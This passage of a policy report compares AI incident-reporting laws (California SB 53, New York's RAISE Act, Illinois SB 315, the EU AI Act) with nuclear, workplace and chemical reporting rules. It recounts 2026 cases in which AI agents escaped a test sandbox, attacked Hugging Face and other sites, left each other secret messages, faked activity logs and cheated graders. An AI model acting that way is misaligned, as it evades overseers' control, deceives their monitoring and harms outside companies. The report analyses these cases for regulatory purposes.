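These studies are good evidence that self-disclosure is more than a publicity exercise, but weaker evidence that disclosure itself makes a company safer, because companies choose whether to disclose. A new manager who cares about safety might both report an old violation and repair the tanks. Facilities also report their own toxic releases, so some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in what they report.

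Inspectors disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One told the researchers that she would be less suspicious of a facility that had disclosed a violation, while another said he would be more suspicious, since a company that makes mistakes in one area probably makes them in others. The results suggest that a company's history can help inspectors interpret a disclosure. AI regulators have little history to consult, so they would find it harder to tell a careful developer from one that had disclosed a minor violation to make a good impression.

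Companies may also need pressure before they disclose. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that facilities disclosed more often after inspections, enforcement or targeted scrutiny. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, in which a lower penalty for self-reporting attracts only people who think they might be caught.

### Self-disclosure and hazard monitoring compared

A company self-discloses when it reports that it broke a rule, whereas hazard monitoring involves looking for dangers, including those no rule covers. People confuse the two partly because a company can use the same computer records for both.

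| | Self-disclosure | Hazard monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company suspects that it has broken a rule | No trigger is needed, because the search is routine |
| Evidence | What the company did, which rule it broke, how long the breach lasted and how it corrected it | Records of ordinary activity, including cases in which nothing went wrong |
| Incentive | A smaller fine, or none | Fewer accidents and lower costs, sometimes with legal protection for the data |
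| Recipient | The authority that enforces the rule | Mainly the company's own safety staff; other companies or a regulator may receive data without names |
| Legal risk | The authority may reject the disclosure and use it as evidence | The search may uncover a breach, or later prove that the company knew of a danger |
| Measure of success | The company corrects the breach and doesn't repeat it | The company finds dangers and reduces them before anyone is hurt |

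If the company in the invented example had made a binding commitment to keep the sandbox sealed, it could disclose the stray login as a breach, fix the network rule and close the case. But the model would still tend to use any password it found. A company monitoring for hazards would look for the same behaviour elsewhere, whether or not any rule applied.

A company that only discloses breaches may correct its paperwork but leave a hazard in place. If it only monitors hazards, it may find a breach and have no safe way to report it. An AI regulator that wanted to learn about both would need to reduce penalties for disclosed breaches and offer some other reward or protection for reports of hazards.

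### Breaking one's own safety framework

California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own commitments can also break the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

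The developer writes most of the rules itself, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

The policy group ARI makes a similar criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It argues that the law lets a company publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, and drop a commitment by publishing a new version. ARI also objects that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

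The law therefore gives developers little financial reason to confess. Even if a developer had a 20% chance of getting caught and would then pay the maximum fine, its expected fine for staying silent would be $200,000, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. SB 53 doesn't promise a smaller fine to developers that come forward, although the attorney general could choose to seek one. A developer that confessed might therefore pay more than the expected fine for staying silent.

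Some developers have nevertheless admitted to lapses. When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, before SB 53 existed, it said it had not fully met the earlier version's requirements. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and it had not always used standard techniques that might have improved the model's test performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new policy required the executive responsible for it to investigate possible non-compliance and inform the board of substantial cases.

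Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses when no reduced penalty was on offer. But most of them were procedural, like most of the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA. Anthropic also decided how serious they were with no outside authority involved, though such an authority might have agreed with its assessment.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The best-known allegations under SB 53 have come from an outside nonprofit, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this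 ability.

OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model. The explanation may well reflect what OpenAI had always intended. But unlike an airline in a dispute over an FAA rule, a developer that writes, interprets and applies its own rule can settle a dispute by explaining what the rule was supposed to mean, unless a court or the attorney general disagrees.

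In September, the Midas Project made a broader accusation, alleging that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. This time the dispute concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. Forlini reports that the framework commits OpenAI to assess each new model in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI is supposed to assign the model one of three risk tiers in each area, which determine the safeguards it needs.

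OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards (safety reports) did not mention the tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control. The gap matters because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company that summer.

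OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

This reply would be stronger if OpenAI had shown where its existing assessments covered loss of control. OpenAI introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* as focused on "specific regulatory obligations" and listed loss of control among the risks it covers. The company may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case it could have kept its promise to assess the models. But ARI notes that SB 53 also requires developers to publish the results of the catastrophic risk assessments they conduct, so a private assessment might not be enough. The evidence Forlini describes gives the Midas Project good reason to ask for an official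 answer, but its allegation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

Disputes like this are difficult to resolve through self-disclosure, because a company that believes it has complied has no violation to report. The FAA addresses this by accepting reports of "apparent" violations, which it closes without action if it finds no violation. An AI authority could offer developers the same option when the meaning of their own frameworks is unclear. A developer could then ask for a ruling without admitting guilt, and the public would not have to rely on a watchdog to notice that a section was missing from a system card.

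### Investigations after the 2026 disclosures

About five weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation into the incident. Axios reports that other state attorneys general had also asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. A senator wrote to Meta after it confirmed that one of its models had attacked another company.

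Officials might have opened the same inquiries if neither company had said anything, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and gone to the police, and journalists reported Meta's incident before the company confirmed it. Officials might also have suspected a cover-up if the companies had stayed silent. A subpoena or a request to preserve documents doesn't establish that a company broke a rule.

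These inquiries could still discourage the next developer from disclosing, because a detailed public account shows investigators which documents to request, even if they would have investigated anyway. The EPA partly addresses this fear by promising not to request audit reports routinely, but it can still demand information when it has independent evidence of a violation. A similar promise would have done little for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had independent evidence. It would matter more to a developer that, like Anthropic, finds an incident in its own records that even the victims have not noticed.

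## Compulsory incident reports and what triggers them

A developer that expects subpoenas and lawsuits may prefer to keep quiet, so some governments have begun to require reports of certain AI incidents.

Lawmakers who require incident reports have to decide who must report, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, what it must contain, whether the sender must update it, and what the penalty is for failing to report. The trigger matters most, because the other rules don't apply to an event that doesn't meet it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's new reporting law did not cover the intrusion.

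### How nuclear plants report

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two main reporting rules for power reactors, 10 CFR 50.72 and 10 CFR 50.73. As revised in 2000, they require the company that holds the plant's licence to phone the NRC quickly and later submit a full written report.

The deadline for the call depends on the urgency of the event:

- The plant has at most one hour after it declares an emergency.
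- It has four hours if it begins a shutdown that its operating limits require, or if it plans a news release about an event that concerns public health or safety.
- It has eight hours if it finds that one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded, or that a fault could have stopped a safety system from doing its job.

Suppose technicians discover at 9 a.m. that a closed valve would have kept both of a plant's emergency cooling pumps from working. Nobody needed the pumps while the valve was closed, so no harm followed. The plant must still call the NRC by 5 p.m. While the event continues, it must call again at once if safety gets worse and report any plant behaviour that staff do not understand. If engineers later find that the pumps would have run anyway, the plant can retract the notice.

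The written report is due within 60 days of the discovery. It must describe the state of the plant beforehand, the sequence of events, the cause, the consequences for safety and the steps the company will take to prevent a repeat. It must also mention earlier similar events at the same plant. The company must file the report even if the part that failed was minor.

Most of these triggers concern the condition of the plant, so the NRC can learn of a problem before anyone is hurt. They are also fairly easy to apply, because engineers can usually establish whether a barrier has corroded or a pump would have started. But a company can report a problem only after somebody notices it. The reactor lid at Davis-Besse was a seriously degraded barrier, and the cavity in it grew for years before workers found it.

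### California's four kinds of incident

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves.
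- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

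The stray login in the invented example fits none of the four triggers. It hurt nobody, and the model didn't deceive anyone when it used a password it had found.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

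The state's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The form need not cover the cause or earlier warnings. A developer that learns more afterwards may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The $1 million maximum fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents but faces no such fine if it doesn't. The law encourages a company whose models all fall below 10^26 operations to report incidents but doesn't require it to, however capable those models are.

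### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither reporting duty starts until 1 January 2027.

New York's legislature originally chose an earlier trigger. The 2025 bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, and a spokesperson for its author said these could include events that had not yet led to harm. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the law into line with California's, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis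 Wright Tremaine.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", so a developer could argue that the period starts only once it has decided that the event qualifies. That argument is much harder to make under New York's wording.

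New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office could, for example, ask for a fuller account after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. It can designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow in place of the state's, but it can't add questions about causes.

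The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act again uses the four Californian categories and a 72-hour deadline. Developers must report to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. From 2028, large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

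### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a different trigger. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

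- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is still a list of harms, but a much longer one than California's, and a single serious injury can be enough.

The Act doesn't define "undue delay", but Commitment 9 of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A company that signs the Code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. The time begins when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the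 incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed, which can include near misses.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act's general duty, but not by the Code's deadlines. The duty began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies.

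| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
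| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Updates | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks under the Code, then a final report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

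The Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches probably fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than anything in the American laws. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. Lawyers could still dispute whether an attack that injured nobody was a "serious incident" under the Act, and the Commission could not yet impose fines.

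### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify in California?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the intrusion against California's definition within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Three of the four categories did not apply, because nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. For the fourth, they examined three elements, all of which an incident must meet.

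The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents had got round their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

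More evidence came out in August. The news site Mission Local reports that, according to METR's investigation, agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception, but it doesn't settle the legal question. The deception attempts OpenAI observed targeted its grading software and did not change its monitors' logs. A lawyer for the company could argue that a grader is neither a control nor a monitor. The agents did defeat a control when they escaped the sandbox, but by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously a deceptive technique.

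The second element is that the behaviour occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The test required OpenAI's models to hack, but only the test's own targets, and OpenAI had not designed it to make them deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, which seems right because the exception protects developers who deliberately give a model the chance to cheat to see whether it will, and OpenAI had not done that.

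The last element, that the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible damage, and that an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. There is also a reasonable argument that the incident met this element. Two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk are cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. If they could do this to Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI noticing, similar agents were presumably more likely to cause $1 billion in damage one day than people had thought. But "demonstrates" is a strong word, and a developer deciding whether to report has an incentive to read it strictly.

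The state reached the same result, possibly through the same strict reading. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local does not report which element he thought was missing. It adds that SB 53 also did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or an episode in May in which agents linked to OpenAI took over a German website.

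The conclusion that the law did not apply made little difference to what the public learned about Hugging Face, at least at first. If the law had applied, and the 15 days had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send the state a short statement, but it published one on 21 July. A duty to report would have mattered more in May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and OpenAI told nobody outside the company.

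### How amendments narrowed the law

California's trigger was broader in the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, gives the definition at that stage. The bill changed substantially on 5 September, about a week before the legislature passed it.

| Event | Reportable under the July draft | Reportable under the final law |
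|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test designed for that | Always, if it does so to subvert controls or monitoring | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
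| Catastrophic risk materialises | Based on more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Based on more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

The change in the last row made the law broader, but the other three removed most of the cases in which the state would have heard about a danger before anyone was hurt.

The July draft would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, and they had imposed costs on another company, which could count as damage to its property rights. The fourth category would also have been easier to meet without having to show a higher catastrophic risk.

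A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (11 September 2025), attributes the narrowing to an effort "to address opposition concerns". It lists many other concessions, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for each change. A spokesperson for the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions, but Wiener's office would not explain individual edits.

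Critics objected most to the change on stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards. Any injury might come months later in another country, and investigators might never trace it to the theft. A report at that point would be too late to help the authorities find the thief or warn likely victims.

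Wiener had proposed a tougher law, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He may be right, but he was running for Congress at the time, and the bill isn't clear on this point. SB 1047 required an incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as it could under SB 53.

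### Attempts to strengthen the rules

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026, after the intrusion, they publicly called on California to strengthen SB 53. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the intrusion. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

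SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for Newsom's office defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but that is only partly true of its reporting duty.

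On 18 September Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) reports that the governor told state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch", which had been part of the bill he vetoed. Earlier that month Newsom had signed a law on certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. On 18 November his office announced steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These measures may give the state other ways to learn about dangerous models, but a governor can't change the four categories by executive order because they are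 set by statute.

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). More general laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people after certain breaches of their personal data. In a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, these laws could require the victim to report the attack but not the company whose models carried it out.

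Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap:

- A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026, before the intrusion, would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- Senate negotiators discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.
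- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- Another group of senators proposed disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

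All of these were still proposals in late September. The Senate draft poses a particular risk to incident reporting. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, developers would have fewer reporting obligations than they have now.

### Should a report wait for harm?

Supporters of narrow triggers want the reporting duty to be clear. A company and a prosecutor can usually agree on whether somebody died, but they may argue for months over whether a model deceived anyone. Hochul made a similar complaint about New York's original bill. A company that can't tell what the law requires may report everything to be safe, or report nothing and trust that nobody can prove it had to.

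Narrow triggers also keep the number of reports low. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A badly worded early trigger could overwhelm a small agency. In Anthropic's records, for example, millions of transcripts showed signs of internet access, but only a handful involved a serious attack.

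In 2018 the nuclear industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate notices for events that are not emergencies. It argued partly that the NRC's inspectors at each plant would hear about them anyway. AI companies have no government inspectors on site, so the argument is a poor one for them, though it may be a good one for nuclear plants.

The main argument for earlier triggers is that a report is most useful before harm occurs. If an AI system killed more than 50 people, the government would almost certainly find out without a report. Arnold and Llerena argue that laws should at least cover stolen models and loss of control, even when nobody has been hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety and security.

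They also object to California's fourth category because a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or a higher catastrophic risk until someone investigates it. The law therefore requires a report only after an investigation has found one of these, even though the report might have been what prompted the investigation. Nuclear plants avoid this problem because they can report first and retract later.

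A trigger that doesn't require harm can be as definite as one that requires a death. California's only trigger of this kind is also its vaguest, which makes the clarity argument for harm-based triggers look stronger than it is. Engineers can check their records to see whether a model reached the live internet from a test environment that was supposed to be sealed, much as nuclear engineers can check a valve. Arnold and Llerena suggest "unexpected" events as a trigger, which would be much harder to apply, since nearly everything about a new model is unexpected to someone. They would let an agency refine the list as people learn which events matter.

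The burden also depends on how much each report must include. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, a fuller account after the company has dealt with the incident, and periodic reports for less urgent matters. This is close to the NRC's system. They also want agencies to be able to investigate and to require answers to questions such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took and whether the developer had seen similar incidents before.

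The last question matters because OpenAI's first public statement in July omitted its earlier warnings, which the nuclear rules would have required a plant to mention. Voluntary investigations have limits too. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

Earlier triggers could also give companies more reason not to look for problems, since they would have to report more of what they found. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid a report by skipping the test that would have triggered it. Lawmakers could set minimum requirements for monitoring too.

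An earlier trigger could require a report within 15 days of a model under test or in training reaching the internet without permission. If California had had this rule when OpenAI's agents did so on 26 May 2026, the report would have been due on 10 June, a month before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, somebody at OpenAI would have had to write it and somebody senior would probably have had to approve it, so the company's leaders might have known about the agents' behaviour before they restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

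## Legal duties that reach hazards no rule names

A law that requires a report whenever a model under test reaches the internet covers only that danger. Lawmakers regulating older industries have had to deal with dangers they couldn't list, such as the side effects of drugs not yet invented. American law uses at least four kinds of duty to cover such dangers.

| | Workplaces: general duty clause | Chemicals: section 8(e) | Medicines: 15-day alert | Airlines: safety management system |
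|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A "recognized" hazard likely to cause death or serious harm | Information that suggests a substantial risk | A reaction that is serious and not on the drug's label | A new or changed operation, or signs of a hazard in routine monitoring |
| Standard of knowledge | The employer or its industry knew, or the hazard was obvious | What the company has, plus what a prudent company would know | The company received a report, whether or not the drug was to blame | The hazard was foreseeable, and the airline must look for it |
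| What the company must do | Remove or reduce the hazard | Tell the EPA within 30 days | Tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, and investigate | Assess the risk, control it and check that the control works |
| Enforcement | Fines and orders to correct the hazard | Fines for each day of silence | Loss of the drug's approval, or prosecution | Fines, or loss of the licence to operate |

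### Hazards that an employer "recognized"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, writes detailed standards for familiar dangers such as scaffolding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act*, Congress apparently realised in 1970 that OSHA could never write a standard for every kind of job, so it added a catch-all called the general duty clause. The clause requires employers to protect their staff from any "recognized" hazard that is killing or seriously injuring people, or is likely to. OSHA uses it only where no standard covers the hazard (Fairfax, 2003, *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause*).

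The agency has to prove four things, which the National Law Review sets out:

- the employer failed to remove a hazard that endangered its employees;
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
- the hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- there was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

The obvious difficulty with a new danger is showing that it is recognized. Knowledge of the danger in a different industry generally doesn't count. Common sense can replace that knowledge only in "flagrant or obvious cases", according to another article in the National Law Review.

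Suppose a warehouse buys a robot whose arm sometimes swings without warning. Car factories have known about the fault for years, but nobody in warehousing has, so OSHA would probably lose a case against the warehouse. If the arm narrowly missed a worker and a supervisor recorded the near miss, the employer would know about the hazard, and OSHA could act before the robot hurt anyone.

OSHA can order an employer to correct a hazard and impose a fine, which in 2025 could reach $16,550 for a serious violation and about ten times as much for a wilful one. The agency recorded roughly 1,600 violations of the general duty clause in fiscal 2010, compared with more than 9,000 of the scaffolding standard, according to Safety+Health's *The General Duty Clause*.

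### SeaWorld and fair warning

In February 2010, a killer whale named Tilikum killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando. No OSHA standard covered close work with killer whales, so in August the agency cited SeaWorld for a wilful violation of the general duty clause, according to OSHA (2012). SeaWorld argued that neither it nor its industry had recognised the hazard, and that there was no feasible way to remove it (Justia, *Sea World of Florida, LLC v. Solis*, 2014).

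The D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, upheld the finding of a violation by two votes to one. Occupational Health & Safety's *The SeaWorld Case* (2014) quotes the majority's finding of "substantial record evidence" that SeaWorld knew its precautions were inadequate. Much of that evidence came from the company's own incident reports and its special rules for Tilikum, which had been involved in two earlier deaths. The fine was only $7,000 because a judge had found the violation serious but not wilful. SeaWorld also had to keep its trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance from the whales during shows.

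SeaWorld argued that it lacked fair warning, since the clause does not specify how close a trainer may get to a whale. Courts assess this objection by asking whether a prudent person who knew the circumstances would have had fair warning of what the law required. The majority thought SeaWorld did, because it had already taken similar precautions after earlier incidents.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, asking who should decide that a risk is too high for "eager and willing participants" (quoted in Seyfarth's *DC Circuit Denies Review of OSHA Citation Against SeaWorld*, 2014). An industry lawyer had earlier questioned why OSHA didn't propose a rule instead, according to Inside Washington Publishers' *OSHA Hails Judge's Decision Upholding General Duty Use In Whale Mauling Case* (2012). A rule would have given clearer warning, but very few employers keep killer whales, and the general duty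 clause would have no purpose if OSHA had to write a rule for every rare danger before acting.

More troubling, OSHA acted only after a trainer had died. The clause allows it to act earlier, but an inspector has to hear about the hazard first, and inspectors often come only after a death. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, they are also to cite a hazard only if they can document that an employee was exposed to it in the previous six months. An employer's own records may be the best proof that it recognised a hazard, so an employer that never writes anything down is harder to penalise.

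Even a worker's death may not be enough to prove a violation of the general duty clause. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* lists heat illness as an example of a hazard without a standard. In 2012 a 60-year-old temporary worker collapsed on his first day on a roof for the Ohio company A.H. Sturgill, and later died. In 2019 the commission that hears appeals against OSHA's citations threw out the case, holding that OSHA had proved neither that the heat that day was a hazard under the clause nor that there was a feasible remedy.

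### Information that suggests a substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 can require a company to report a danger that nobody in its industry has recognised. A company that makes, processes or distributes chemicals must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, unless it knows that the agency already has adequate information. According to the Environmental Appeals Board's decision in *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc* (2015), Congress added this duty after hearing allegations that industry groups had withheld evidence that vinyl chloride and another chemical caused cancer.

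A company may have to report a chemical's risk even if the chemical hasn't exceeded any legal limit or hurt anyone. EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, a page of questions and answers, explains how the agency interprets the duty. A risk is substantial if it is of considerable concern because of how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The company can't weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. Preliminary results can be enough to require a report. For the gravest effects, such as cancer and birth defects, the company should report even without evidence that anyone has been exposed, because the EPA assumes people are exposed to chemicals on the market.

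"Immediately" means within 30 calendar days, or by telephone at once if the chemical is causing an emergency.

The company doesn't have to search for such information, but it is responsible for what a prudent company in its position would know. It can't escape the duty through negligence or by deliberately avoiding bad news. Independent laboratories and consultants have no duty to report, so the EPA depends on their clients to do it. Under an AI law with the same exemption, Irregular would not have had to report its faulty test environments, though Anthropic and Meta might have had to.

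### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The EPA's best-known case under section 8(e) concerned PFOA, a detergent-like chemical that DuPont had used since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't occur in nature, and the human body takes more than four years to get rid of half of it. At the time, no health-based limit applied to PFOA.

The fullest account is in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*, a memo by the EPA's head of enforcement, Nakayama (2005), and in the attached complaints, which contain the EPA's allegations. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement With EPA*, and said it had read the reporting rules differently.

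In March 1981, DuPont's supplier, 3M, warned that PFOA might cause birth defects, because researchers had seen damaged eyes in some newborn rats. Later studies could not reproduce this result. DuPont tested the blood of eight pregnant employees at the plant. One had a PFOA level of 0.078 parts per million. Her baby was born that April and appeared normal, but the umbilical cord blood contained 0.055 parts per million, which showed that the chemical had passed from mother to foetus. In December, a memo from the plant relayed a question from a mother whose child had 0.4 parts per million in its blood, about whether a baby's liver was easier to damage than an adult's.

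DuPont told the EPA in March 1982 that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but didn't mention that it had found the same thing in one of its employees.

In 1984, DuPont also found PFOA in the public water supplies of two nearby communities, Lubeck in West Virginia and Little Hocking in Ohio. It kept testing, and a 1988 sample from the home of the employee who wrote the memo about the results contained 2.2 parts per billion. In June 1991, DuPont set its own drinking water guideline at 1 part per billion. That August, it measured 3.9 parts per billion in a Lubeck home.

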